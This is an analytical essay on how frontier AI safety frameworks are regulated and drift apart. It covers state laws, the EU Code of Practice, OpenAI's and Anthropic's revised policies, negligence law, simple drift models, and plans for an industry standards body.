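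Several other provisions discourage vagueness. A developer can't leave out an awkward topic, because its framework must address all ten. It must also publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. And California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claims to have tested a model thoroughly could violate this prohibition even if its framework never promised thorough testing.

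But the rule on changes allows a company to weaken its framework first and explain afterward. Critics can respond to the explanation, but no state official has to approve it. New York has more scope to tighten its rules. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will be able to issue regulations and consider further reporting requirements, so it could eventually specify how much detail is enough.

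California's law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a future procurement clause required a developer to remove a safeguard it had promised in its framework to keep, the contract would override the developer's duty under state law.

### The European code and the company that refused it

The European Union's Code of Practice sets out in more detail what a framework should contain. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a provider can use the Code to show that it does so. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way. Signing gives a provider a fairly clear idea of what the European Commission will look for, though the Code does not create the presumption of conformity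 that comes with a harmonised standard.

Every signatory of the safety and security chapter has to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. It must also set measurable tiers of risk, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and report to the Commission's AI Office on each covered model. The shared list reduces differences in which threats the frameworks cover. Companies still write their own tiers, though, so two signatories can set different limits for the same danger.

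The technology news site CIO Dive reported that OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed the whole Code that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required.

The Act still applies to Meta despite its refusal to sign, and Meta does have a safety framework, which was one of the six that contained all nine of METR's elements in December 2025. But Meta may not organise its risks as the signatories do, and European officials will have to judge its approach separately. xAI signed only in part, but on catastrophic risk it accepted the same commitments as the companies that signed everything.

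### OpenAI's two frameworks

A company subject to both California's SB 53 and the European code could rewrite its voluntary framework to satisfy them or write a separate document. OpenAI kept its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* and published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The new document is both OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the European code. Anthropic also uses separate documents.

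| | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Baseline legal requirements |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| Dangers with levels or tiers | Biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | The same three, with self-improvement under "loss of control"; tiers for other loss-of-control risks are exploratory |
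| Meaningful help for novices with known biological or chemical threats | High | Tier 2 |
| Response at the top level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt; no deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |

The tiers for biological threats and cyberattacks reuse the older framework's language. Tier 2 for biology, like the older framework's High level, covers "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against a 2021 baseline. OpenAI presents the newer document as applying the relevant parts of the older one, and for these tiers it does. Tests designed for one should usually work for the other.

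The European Code's common list of risks can make a company discuss a danger without making it set a limit. The Code's influence is clearest on manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, but the subject reappears in its compliance document because the Code requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", sets out no tiers for this danger, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Similarly, nuclear and radiological weapons appear in the name of a category whose upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats.

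The difference at the top level matters more. The *Preparedness Framework* requires a halt to development at the Critical level. Tier 3 for cyberattacks in the compliance document describes nearly the same capability, but OpenAI does not promise there to stop developing every model that reaches it. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and the document allows continued development and internal use when the risk is acceptable.

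Astra reached the Critical level in 2026. California's attorney general would have difficulty enforcing a halt in a similar case, because OpenAI named a different document as its legal framework. OpenAI's strictest promise appears not to be in the text that SB 53 requires it to follow.

The attorney general could point out that OpenAI says the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail on who approves releases. SB 53 also defines a framework as a set of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which is broad enough to cover the older *Preparedness Framework*. The ban on misleading statements might also apply if OpenAI claimed to follow the *Preparedness Framework* while ignoring it. These arguments are plausible, but harder to make than a claim that OpenAI broke a plain promise in its official framework.

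Keeping the documents separate also has a reasonable purpose. OpenAI says it wants the *Preparedness Framework* to advance the science of managing severe risks and to go beyond legal requirements where appropriate. If OpenAI could be penalized over every ambitious sentence in it, the company's lawyers might take those sentences out. A separate document for legal obligations leaves OpenAI free to experiment in the framework. But outsiders then have to find out which promise is legally enforceable, and that one may be weaker.

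Much of the compliance document is also cautiously worded. OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so it would be unlikely to breach that statement by consulting nobody. It says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had done so. This records its handling of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex in a document with legal standing, but as an example of past practice, without a promise to do the same every time.

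A small paraphrase can change which harms a definition appears to cover. California's definition counts death or serious injury to more than 50 people, while OpenAI's summary gives the example of more than 50 fatalities. An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 60 would meet the legal definition but not match OpenAI's example. OpenAI adopts the statutory definition elsewhere in the document, which probably settles the matter, but a reader who relied on the summary alone would misunderstand the threshold.

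### What an auditor can check

The Illinois law gives outsiders a way to find out whether a company follows its framework. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have, or have access to, technical expertise in frontier-model safety, and can see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes.

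The auditor then reports whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements, describes any material departures and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general also receives a redacted copy, although another clause provides for unredacted reports in the state's possession. How much officials can see may therefore be disputed.

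California considered requiring audits before Illinois did. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill became law. If Illinois keeps its timetable, its audits will begin two years earlier than California's would have.

An Illinois auditor checks a company against its own text, so the audit has the same weakness as the framework duty. It is much easier for an auditor to establish that a company missed a quarterly test than that it failed to act "as appropriate". Because audits make breaches easier to detect, they also give companies more reason to make promises that nobody can clearly breach. An auditor could report that a promise was too vague to check, and if several auditors did so publicly, companies might prefer to rewrite such promises.

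Auditors could also help make decisions more consistent. A firm that audits several developers would see whether they treat similar evidence alike, even if the developers never mention one another. But companies may restrict note-taking, require auditors to work on their premises and impose confidentiality, which would limit what an auditor could carry from one case to the next. Illinois also requires large developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments, which may help more because outsiders could compare many of them without copying results out of long system cards.

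California has since chosen a voluntary approach. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, with requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. Developers can stay out without penalty.

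CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. The law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. It does not regulate the content of developers' frameworks.

SB 813 might do more than Illinois's audits for the developers that take part. A California State Assembly committee, analysing the bill before its final amendments, described the verification organisations as "super-auditors" able to assess whether a system exceeds minimum legal requirements. That requires a standard beyond the company's own promises. The law provides for working groups to help identify safety standards, and these groups could eventually propose common tests. But the most cautious developers may volunteer first, which would leave the widest gaps unaddressed.

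On 10 November 2026, Australia announced a plan to combine the two main techniques by legislating both safety frameworks and independent evaluation. The plan binds no developer unless it becomes law. Its effect on consistency would depend largely on what evaluators were asked to judge. Applying one set of tests would hold companies to a common rule, while checking each company only against its own framework would add another enforcer of promises that differ between companies.

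### Common practice as evidence of reasonable care

Voluntary norms can also gain legal force without a new statute. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and common practice in the defendant's industry is evidence of what is reasonable. But that evidence isn't conclusive, as an American appeals court explained in *The T.J. Hooper* in 1932.

In March 1928, two tugboats were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Radio broadcasts had warned of bad weather, but the tugs had no working receivers. Most tug owners at the time did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand held that the tugs should have had them anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but he reasoned that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts therefore have the final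 say on what care requires.

Suppose a developer releases a model without filters on biological requests, and someone uses it to make a weapon. Victims could point out that all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include deployment safeguards, which would be strong evidence that a reasonable developer would have had some. They would have weaker support for claiming that the developer should have stopped training the model, because only eight of the frameworks include conditions for halting development. It would be difficult to prove that the developer crossed an industry threshold, because the industry has no common threshold.

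A developer could use the same evidence in its defence by showing that it did what its competitors did. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, this defence is useful but not complete, because a court could still find all the developers careless if they all neglected a cheap and effective safeguard that was available.

California and New York may have made it easier to prove that having a framework is common practice. Both legislatures recorded that the major developers had already established frameworks "as an industry best practice". A victim could quote that finding against a developer that had no framework. It would help less in a dispute over what a framework should have contained.

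Plaintiffs could also use a developer's framework as evidence against it. American courts often let juries hear that a company broke its internal rules, without treating those rules as the legal standard. In California, a victim might argue that the court should presume negligence. Courts there can do so when a defendant breaks a statute designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and SB 53 makes a breach of the framework a breach of the statute. The developer would reply that the legislature described its aim as transparency and let only the attorney general seek the civil penalty. Either way, a precise promise again carries more legal risk than a vague one.

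Neither state's law specifies how much weight a court should give a framework in a negligence case. New York's law gives private people no right to sue over violations, and both laws leave existing legal duties in place. A victim would still have to prove that the developer's carelessness contributed to the harm, which may be hard when a criminal chose to misuse the model.

If an appeals court held that reasonable care required a certain safeguard for a certain kind of model, the ruling would bind the trial courts below it, which no developer's decision can do. Developers would then have reason to adopt the safeguard even if their frameworks didn't mention it. But companies can settle claims before judgment, and a settlement creates no precedent.

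## Why do weakly linked norms drift apart?

Weakly linked norms drift apart because their owners revise them separately, make promises that depend on what rivals do, and measure risk against whatever is already on the market. A company can rewrite its safety framework as soon as its leadership agrees, and other companies don't have to follow or even respond. By contrast, an appeals court's ruling on reasonable care would stay in force until a higher court or a legislature changed it. Norms can also differ from the start if several bodies write about the same subject at once. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which changes do harm and which reflect learning.

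### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic called its policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, covered the case where a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not provide at once. The company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those also fell short, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights. It would also pause training any equally capable model until it had met the security standard.

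Version 3.0 removed the general commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay its work in only two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. In the first, competitors can all show that they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic promises to match them. In the second, Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no competitor will soon catch up. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

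*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research institute GovAI, describes this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Its existing protections did not change.

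Anthropic's main reason was that a company that pauses alone may leave the least careful developers in front. It also cited its experience with the policy. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to make a strong case.

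Anthropic also argued that governments had moved slowly and that a single company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards. RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

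Critics saw a broken promise, and PC Gamer quoted Anthropic's original statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, which might have led others to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits an unacceptable risk while defending the release would not have the same effect. They suggest that Anthropic could still have made unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

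Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the rewrite more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment that the company would not follow. This is a reasonable defence of dropping the pledge, but it doesn't cover Anthropic's removal of radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, for which Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text.

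Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its framework in the same way. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as a capability that needed significant investigation, and Anthropic planned to decide in a later edition what threshold and safeguards they required, but the next edition left them out. Less than six months later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The two companies now disagree over cyberattacks partly because Anthropic deleted the subject, which it could do without consulting anyone else in the industry. An ISO committee would have to send a draft to a ballot of national bodies before cutting a subject from a standard.

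### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's policy has always allowed for exceptions, but Williams and Freund show how they widened. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version in 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, and promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In 2026, it moved the dependence on competitors' actions from a footnote into the main structure of the policy.

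OpenAI introduced a similar exception in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would still have to remain more protective than that developer.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival already had. Part of the difference is in what the ratings measure. The 2023 framework rated the risk remaining after safeguards, whereas the 2025 framework rates what a model can do before OpenAI adds them, so a "high" model with good safeguards in 2025 might have counted as "medium" in 2023. But the exception for rivals was a real change. It still appears to be in force, because OpenAI has not announced a replacement for the 2025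 framework, although Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was writing one.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses have different effects when the company is unsure what a competitor has done. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed before it lowers its requirements, so if it is unsure, they stay as they are. Anthropic has to match its competitors only if it has "strong evidence" that they are well protected, so if it is unsure, it has no such duty. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether one of its scenarios applies. If companies publish little about their safeguards, Anthropic's stronger promise may never take effect.

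Conditional promises can also fail because of a misunderstanding. Suppose two companies each keep an expensive safeguard for as long as they believe the other has it. Each year, there is a 10% chance that one wrongly concludes that the other has dropped the safeguard and drops its own in response. The other company then sees a real lapse and does the same. The chance that the safeguard survives ten years is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, even though neither company wanted to be the first to drop it. Companies do have a reason to drop safeguards. For example, Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

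The same kind of promise can raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic doesn't have to delay its models in the meantime. Williams and Freund encourage other companies to make similar commitments. For this to work, companies would have to describe their safeguards in enough detail for others to recognize the better ones.

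### Risk creep

A developer judging whether a model is too dangerous has to decide what to compare it with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes two approaches. A company can use a standard fixed at one date, such as 2023, or it can measure how much risk its model adds to what is already possible, in which case the comparison changes whenever someone releases a new model. The Forum warns that the second approach may allow "risk creep", in which many increases, each too small to cross a threshold, add up to a large one.

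Suppose the industry starts with a model it believes has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe. Each company may release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, and every company uses the full allowance. The first release raises the accepted risk to 1.1 in 1,000, the second raises it to 1.21 in 1,000, and later increases compound in the same way.

| Releases so far | Highest accepted risk, moving comparison | Highest accepted risk, fixed comparison |
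|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1.6 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 6.7 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 |

After ten releases the accepted risk is about 2.6 times the original, because 1.1 to the tenth power is 2.59. Every company has followed the rule, but nobody decided that 2.6 in 1,000 was acceptable. The table shows only the riskiest model. The combined risk from all the models on the market could be higher, unless anyone planning an attack would choose the most helpful one.

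The Forum also sees problems with a fixed comparison, since it could hold back a careful developer while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, and the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If anyone can already download a model that gives certain dangerous instructions, a second company prevents little harm by blocking them, but every later company can make the same argument.

When the Forum examined them, several frameworks compared models with a baseline that shifts over time. Microsoft looked at what a model added to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools, and Meta with everything already available, including other companies' frontier models. A November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, describes how this affected Meta's strictest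 level, at which Meta would stop development if a model could "uniquely enable" at least one complete catastrophic scenario. Read literally, the rule would stop the first company to build such a model, but not a second company whose model could do only what the first one already did.

OpenAI and Anthropic measure some capabilities against a fixed year. This does not fully prevent risk creep, because both companies also let their safeguards depend on what competitors do. A model could cross OpenAI's threshold when compared with 2021 tools and still qualify for weaker safeguards because of a rival's recent release.

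The Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information for others to check. If everyone kept that commitment, the yearly 10% increases would stop. But the Forum also points out that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone, and a promise to be no worse than the baseline would not restore it afterward.

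### Four arbitration institutions write about AI

Norms that several bodies write at the same time can differ even before anyone revises them. Between 2023 and March 2025, four arbitration institutions published guidance on using AI in private disputes: the American Arbitration Association and its international centre (AAA-ICDR), the Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center (SVAMC), the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb) and the Vienna International Arbitral Centre (VIAC). All four stress fairness, transparency and human judgment. Wolters Kluwer's *Soft Law for Anxious Minds and Imaginary Problems*, an essay on an arbitration blog, argues that this agreement is mostly superficial.

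| Institution | Must people disclose that they used AI? | Must an arbitrator consult the parties before using it? |
|---|---|---|
| CIArb | Possibly, especially if AI affects the evidence or the fairness of the procedure; arbitrators may require it | Encouraged for any tool; the arbitrator should not use it if the parties object, unless the guideline counts it as low risk |
| SVAMC | Not generally; it depends on the case | Only before relying on AI-generated content from outside the case record |
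| VIAC | Not assumed, but the parties should discuss it at an early conference | At the arbitrator's discretion |
| AAA-ICDR | Not addressed | General principles only |

An arbitrator who wanted to use an AI tool to summarise 2,000 pages of evidence might need the parties' agreement under the CIArb guideline, but would probably not have to disclose this under SVAMC's, since the material is already in the record. CIArb and SVAMC also define AI differently, and VIAC does not define it, so two arbitrators could agree that people should disclose AI use and still disagree about whether a particular piece of software is AI.

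The essay attributes this to timing, because there were hardly any cases involving AI in arbitration and the drafters had no established practice to describe. It contrasts their work with the International Bar Association's guidelines on conflicts of interest, which 19 practitioners drafted between 2002 and 2004. Those practitioners drew on 13 national reports and decades of real disputes, sorted common situations into red, orange and green lists, and debated drafts in public. By 2015, about 60% of practitioners considered the guidelines highly effective.

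Coordination could also explain the difference. The International Bar Association had more experience to draw on, but it also used one working group and asked other institutions to comment on a shared draft. Four separate groups could have produced four different sets of lists from the same experience. The four institutions that wrote about AI could have agreed on one definition before any cases existed, even if they later had to correct it. Waiting for cases is also easier to justify for disclosure disputes than for biological attacks, where the first case could be a disaster.

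AI companies did read one another's frameworks, but like the arbitration institutions they agreed more easily on general aims than on definitions.

### A simple model of drift

A small calculation can illustrate how much a link slows drift, though it doesn't forecast what any company will do. Two safety texts start at the same point on a scale of strictness, and each revision moves a text up or down at random. The moves are independent of one another, with an average of zero and a variance of 1.

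Without a link, the gap between two texts changes whenever either is revised. The variances of independent revisions add up, so if each revision has a variance of 1, a round in which both texts are revised adds 2 to the expected squared gap. After ten rounds it is 20, and a typical gap is the square root of that, or about 4.5 times the size of a typical revision.

Now suppose that before each random change, both drafters consult a common reference, such as a shared standard, and move their texts 20% of the way toward it. Because both texts move toward the same point by the same proportion, the gap between them also shrinks by 20%. This multiplies the squared gap by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the random changes then add an expected 2. Starting from zero, the expected squared gap is 2 after one round, 0.64 × 2 + 2 = 3.28 after two, and about 4.1 after three.

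Each round adds 2 to the expected squared gap and removes 36% of it, so the squared gap levels off at 2 ÷ 0.36, or about 5.6. After ten rounds it has nearly reached that level, at 5.5. A fairly weak link therefore cuts the expected squared gap by nearly three-quarters compared with no link. The link also reduces differences that exist from the start, like those between the arbitration guidelines. Only about 11% of an initial gap would remain after ten rounds, whereas without a link nothing would reduce it.

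However, agreement between the texts is little evidence of how strict they are. If someone loosens the reference by one unit before every round, the gap between the texts changes exactly as before, because both still move towards the same point. Checking only whether the texts agree would therefore not reveal the loosening. After ten rounds, the reference has loosened by ten units and the average text by about 6.4. Once the texts are five units behind, 20% of the distance is one unit, so they loosen as fast as the reference does.

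| Link between the texts | Expected squared gap after ten rounds | Average strictness of the two texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Wanders at random |
| Fixed reference | 5.5 | Stays near the reference |
| Reference that loosens by one unit a round | 5.5 | Falls by about 6.4 units |
| Each text moves towards the midpoint of the two | 5.5 | Wanders as much as with no link |

The last row resembles a group of companies that promise only to match one another. They stay close together, but nothing keeps them near the level where they started. The loosening reference resembles another of Williams and Freund's concerns, that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might follow its retreat on pausing without also adopting its Risk Reports. A company that had copied the old text and never checked for updates would be out of date, but its framework would not loosen along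 with Anthropic's. A dated reference similarly protects a standard from later changes to the document it cites.

Companies revise their frameworks in response to the same research, incidents and commercial pressure, so real revisions are neither random nor independent. These shared influences tend to keep the texts closer together than one would expect from the model, but they can also push all of them in one direction. A framework also has many parts, and it can become stricter in one while loosening in another.

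### Telling harmful drift from learning

OpenAI pointed out in August 2026 that it had published its first framework well before models approached the capabilities it was then seeing in Astra. A framework that never changed after 2023 would be consistent, but it would leave out everything developers had learned since. Drift is harmful when it weakens or blurs a norm without a good reason that others can examine. This differs from learning, where the norm's owner changes it after finding a mistake or a better method. Outsiders can more easily tell the two apart when the owner gives its reasons and any new evidence, announces the change in advance and keeps a record of the old text.

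The table applies the tests of reasons and evidence to four of Anthropic's changes.

| Change | Stated reason | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: informal estimates replace a fixed safety margin in testing | Nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence | The company's first year of testing under the policy |
| May 2025: the ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by these insiders adds little to the dangers that the standard addresses | None cited; the case depends on reasoning about likely attacks |
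| February 2026: no general pledge to pause | A lone pause could leave less careful developers in front | Ambiguous biology results and slow government action |
| February 2026: radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyber operations leave the policy | None, according to Williams and Freund | None |

The first change looks most like learning. Anthropic had wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the danger level in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not support a confident prediction. It explained the shortfall, judged the risk minimal and changed the rule. Because it gave its reasons, outsiders can see what the judgment was based on, even if they disagree with it.

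The change in May 2025 is harder to classify. The standard had already excluded insiders working for the most sophisticated state attackers, and the revision also excluded employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that they were more likely to get around the safeguards than to steal the weights. That argument is coherent, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards and had to start meeting the standard.

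Some revisions tighten and loosen a rule at the same time. In February 2026 Anthropic set its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons at a model that could "significantly help" a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The current version also covers less destructive weapons, as long as they could do damage at least comparable to COVID-19. But it requires that the model be able to replace scarce human experts, which is a higher bar than significant help. Anthropic said only that the new wording better tracked the threat it was concerned about. Without a worked example of a model that crossed one threshold and not the other, a reader can't tell whether the rule became stricter overall.

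Notice gives outsiders time to object before a change takes effect. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to update the public text before any change took effect. In the current version, it promises to publish changes "prior to or on" the effective date, so it can make them without notice. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. California's law doesn't require advance notice either, since it lets a developer publish and justify a change afterward. Companies could give a few weeks' notice of most revisions with little harm, but a company that found a dangerous loophole would be right to close it immediately.

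Anthropic keeps a better record. It publishes its old versions and a change log, so outsiders can find the weaknesses described here. In May 2026 its website also offered marked-up comparisons for several smaller revisions, but not for the large rewrites of 2024 and 2026. Marked-up copies of those rewrites might be unreadable, but a table listing what happened to each old commitment would have shown that cyber operations had disappeared.

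The old text is just as useful for judging OpenAI. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi criticised the removal of the 2023 threshold for persuasion and quoted it, so readers could see that it had covered models able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critique of the 2025 version, found its structure more sensible and its thinking about tests and safeguards clearer, but objected that the text did not say how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and so was not "much of a commitment". OpenAI may have learned to organise its framework better while promising less in it.

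All four signs help outsiders judge a change, but a self-interested change can show all of them, so the pattern over several revisions also matters. If a company's well-explained changes nearly always made its obligations easier to meet, its explanations would deserve less trust. Anthropic's record is mixed. In April 2026, for example, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

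Anthropic has adopted something like this distinction for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals introduced with version 3.0. The company says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it has failed to reach it. In April, having met its goal of launching several ambitious security projects, it replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. However, the Roadmap's goals are not binding, and Anthropic has not made the same promise about the thresholds and safeguards in the policy itself.

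## Should one industry body set a common standard?

Anthropic could remove cyberattacks from its policy because it didn't need any outside body's agreement. In 2026 several AI companies backed the idea of a self-regulatory organisation, a private body funded by an industry that sets rules for its members and may enforce them. American brokers, nuclear plants and chemical manufacturers already have such organisations. Their experience suggests that common rules have little effect unless members lose something by ignoring them.

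### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published the main proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He asked the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes FINRA as an industry-funded organisation that oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets.

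The new body would choose the benchmarks used to classify models as "frontier" and would work out how to test those models for dangerous capabilities. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that involved national security. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rules could also apply to foreign and open-weight models, but start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt.

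Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the tests at first, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the dangers became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

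Some details of the proposal are imprecise. Hassabis wrote that developers would share models "up to 30 days before release", which sets no minimum, but *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported the period as at least 30 days. In the essay, he said only that the board would include independent experts. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) reported that he envisages an independent majority and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

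The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, TechCentral reported. One attraction for developers is predictability. In June the US government put export controls on two new Anthropic models days after their launch, and Anthropic had to disable both worldwide for about two weeks while it negotiated with no established procedure. With a published test, the company would have known in advance what it had to show. But TechCentral points out that the government would keep its export-control powers and could still act outside the procedure.

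Others wanted something stricter. Dario Amodei would prefer a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told reporters that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the tests mandatory.

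### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Trump administration considered a body supervised by the SEC, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then went ahead without the order.

Most of what is known about their plan comes from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September and based on unnamed sources. The most detailed summary elsewhere is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, written for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The table separates these reports from the companies' public statements.

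| | What companies or their leaders have said | What unnamed sources say |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | OpenAI says it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. | The same three companies |
| Name | None given | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, tentatively |
| Launch | Hassabis hoped for a body by the end of 2026. | End of 2026 or early 2027 |
| Government role | OpenAI will build a voluntary effort "with or without government support". | No government supervision |
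| Functions | OpenAI speaks of "industry-led standards". | Support for outside tests before release, rules for reporting incidents, ways of carrying out existing promises, and qualifications for auditors |
| Its own tests of models | Hassabis proposed them. | Undecided |
| Funding | Hassabis proposed mostly industry money. | No details |
| Membership | No list | Undecided; the first evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-weight developers |

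OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was part of the talks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said they had been under way for several weeks. OpenAI had already promised, in a post on its policy plans, to work with other developers on voluntary standards. Lehane said these standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not respond to requests for comment, though Hassabis posted on X that month to repeat his support for a standards body.

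Second-hand accounts of the plan differ. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) states that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to be chief executive. 李 reports that Krishnan was one of several candidates under discussion, some of whom the group had not yet contacted. Some news aggregators have since reported a formal launch, but none of the three companies appears to have announced one.

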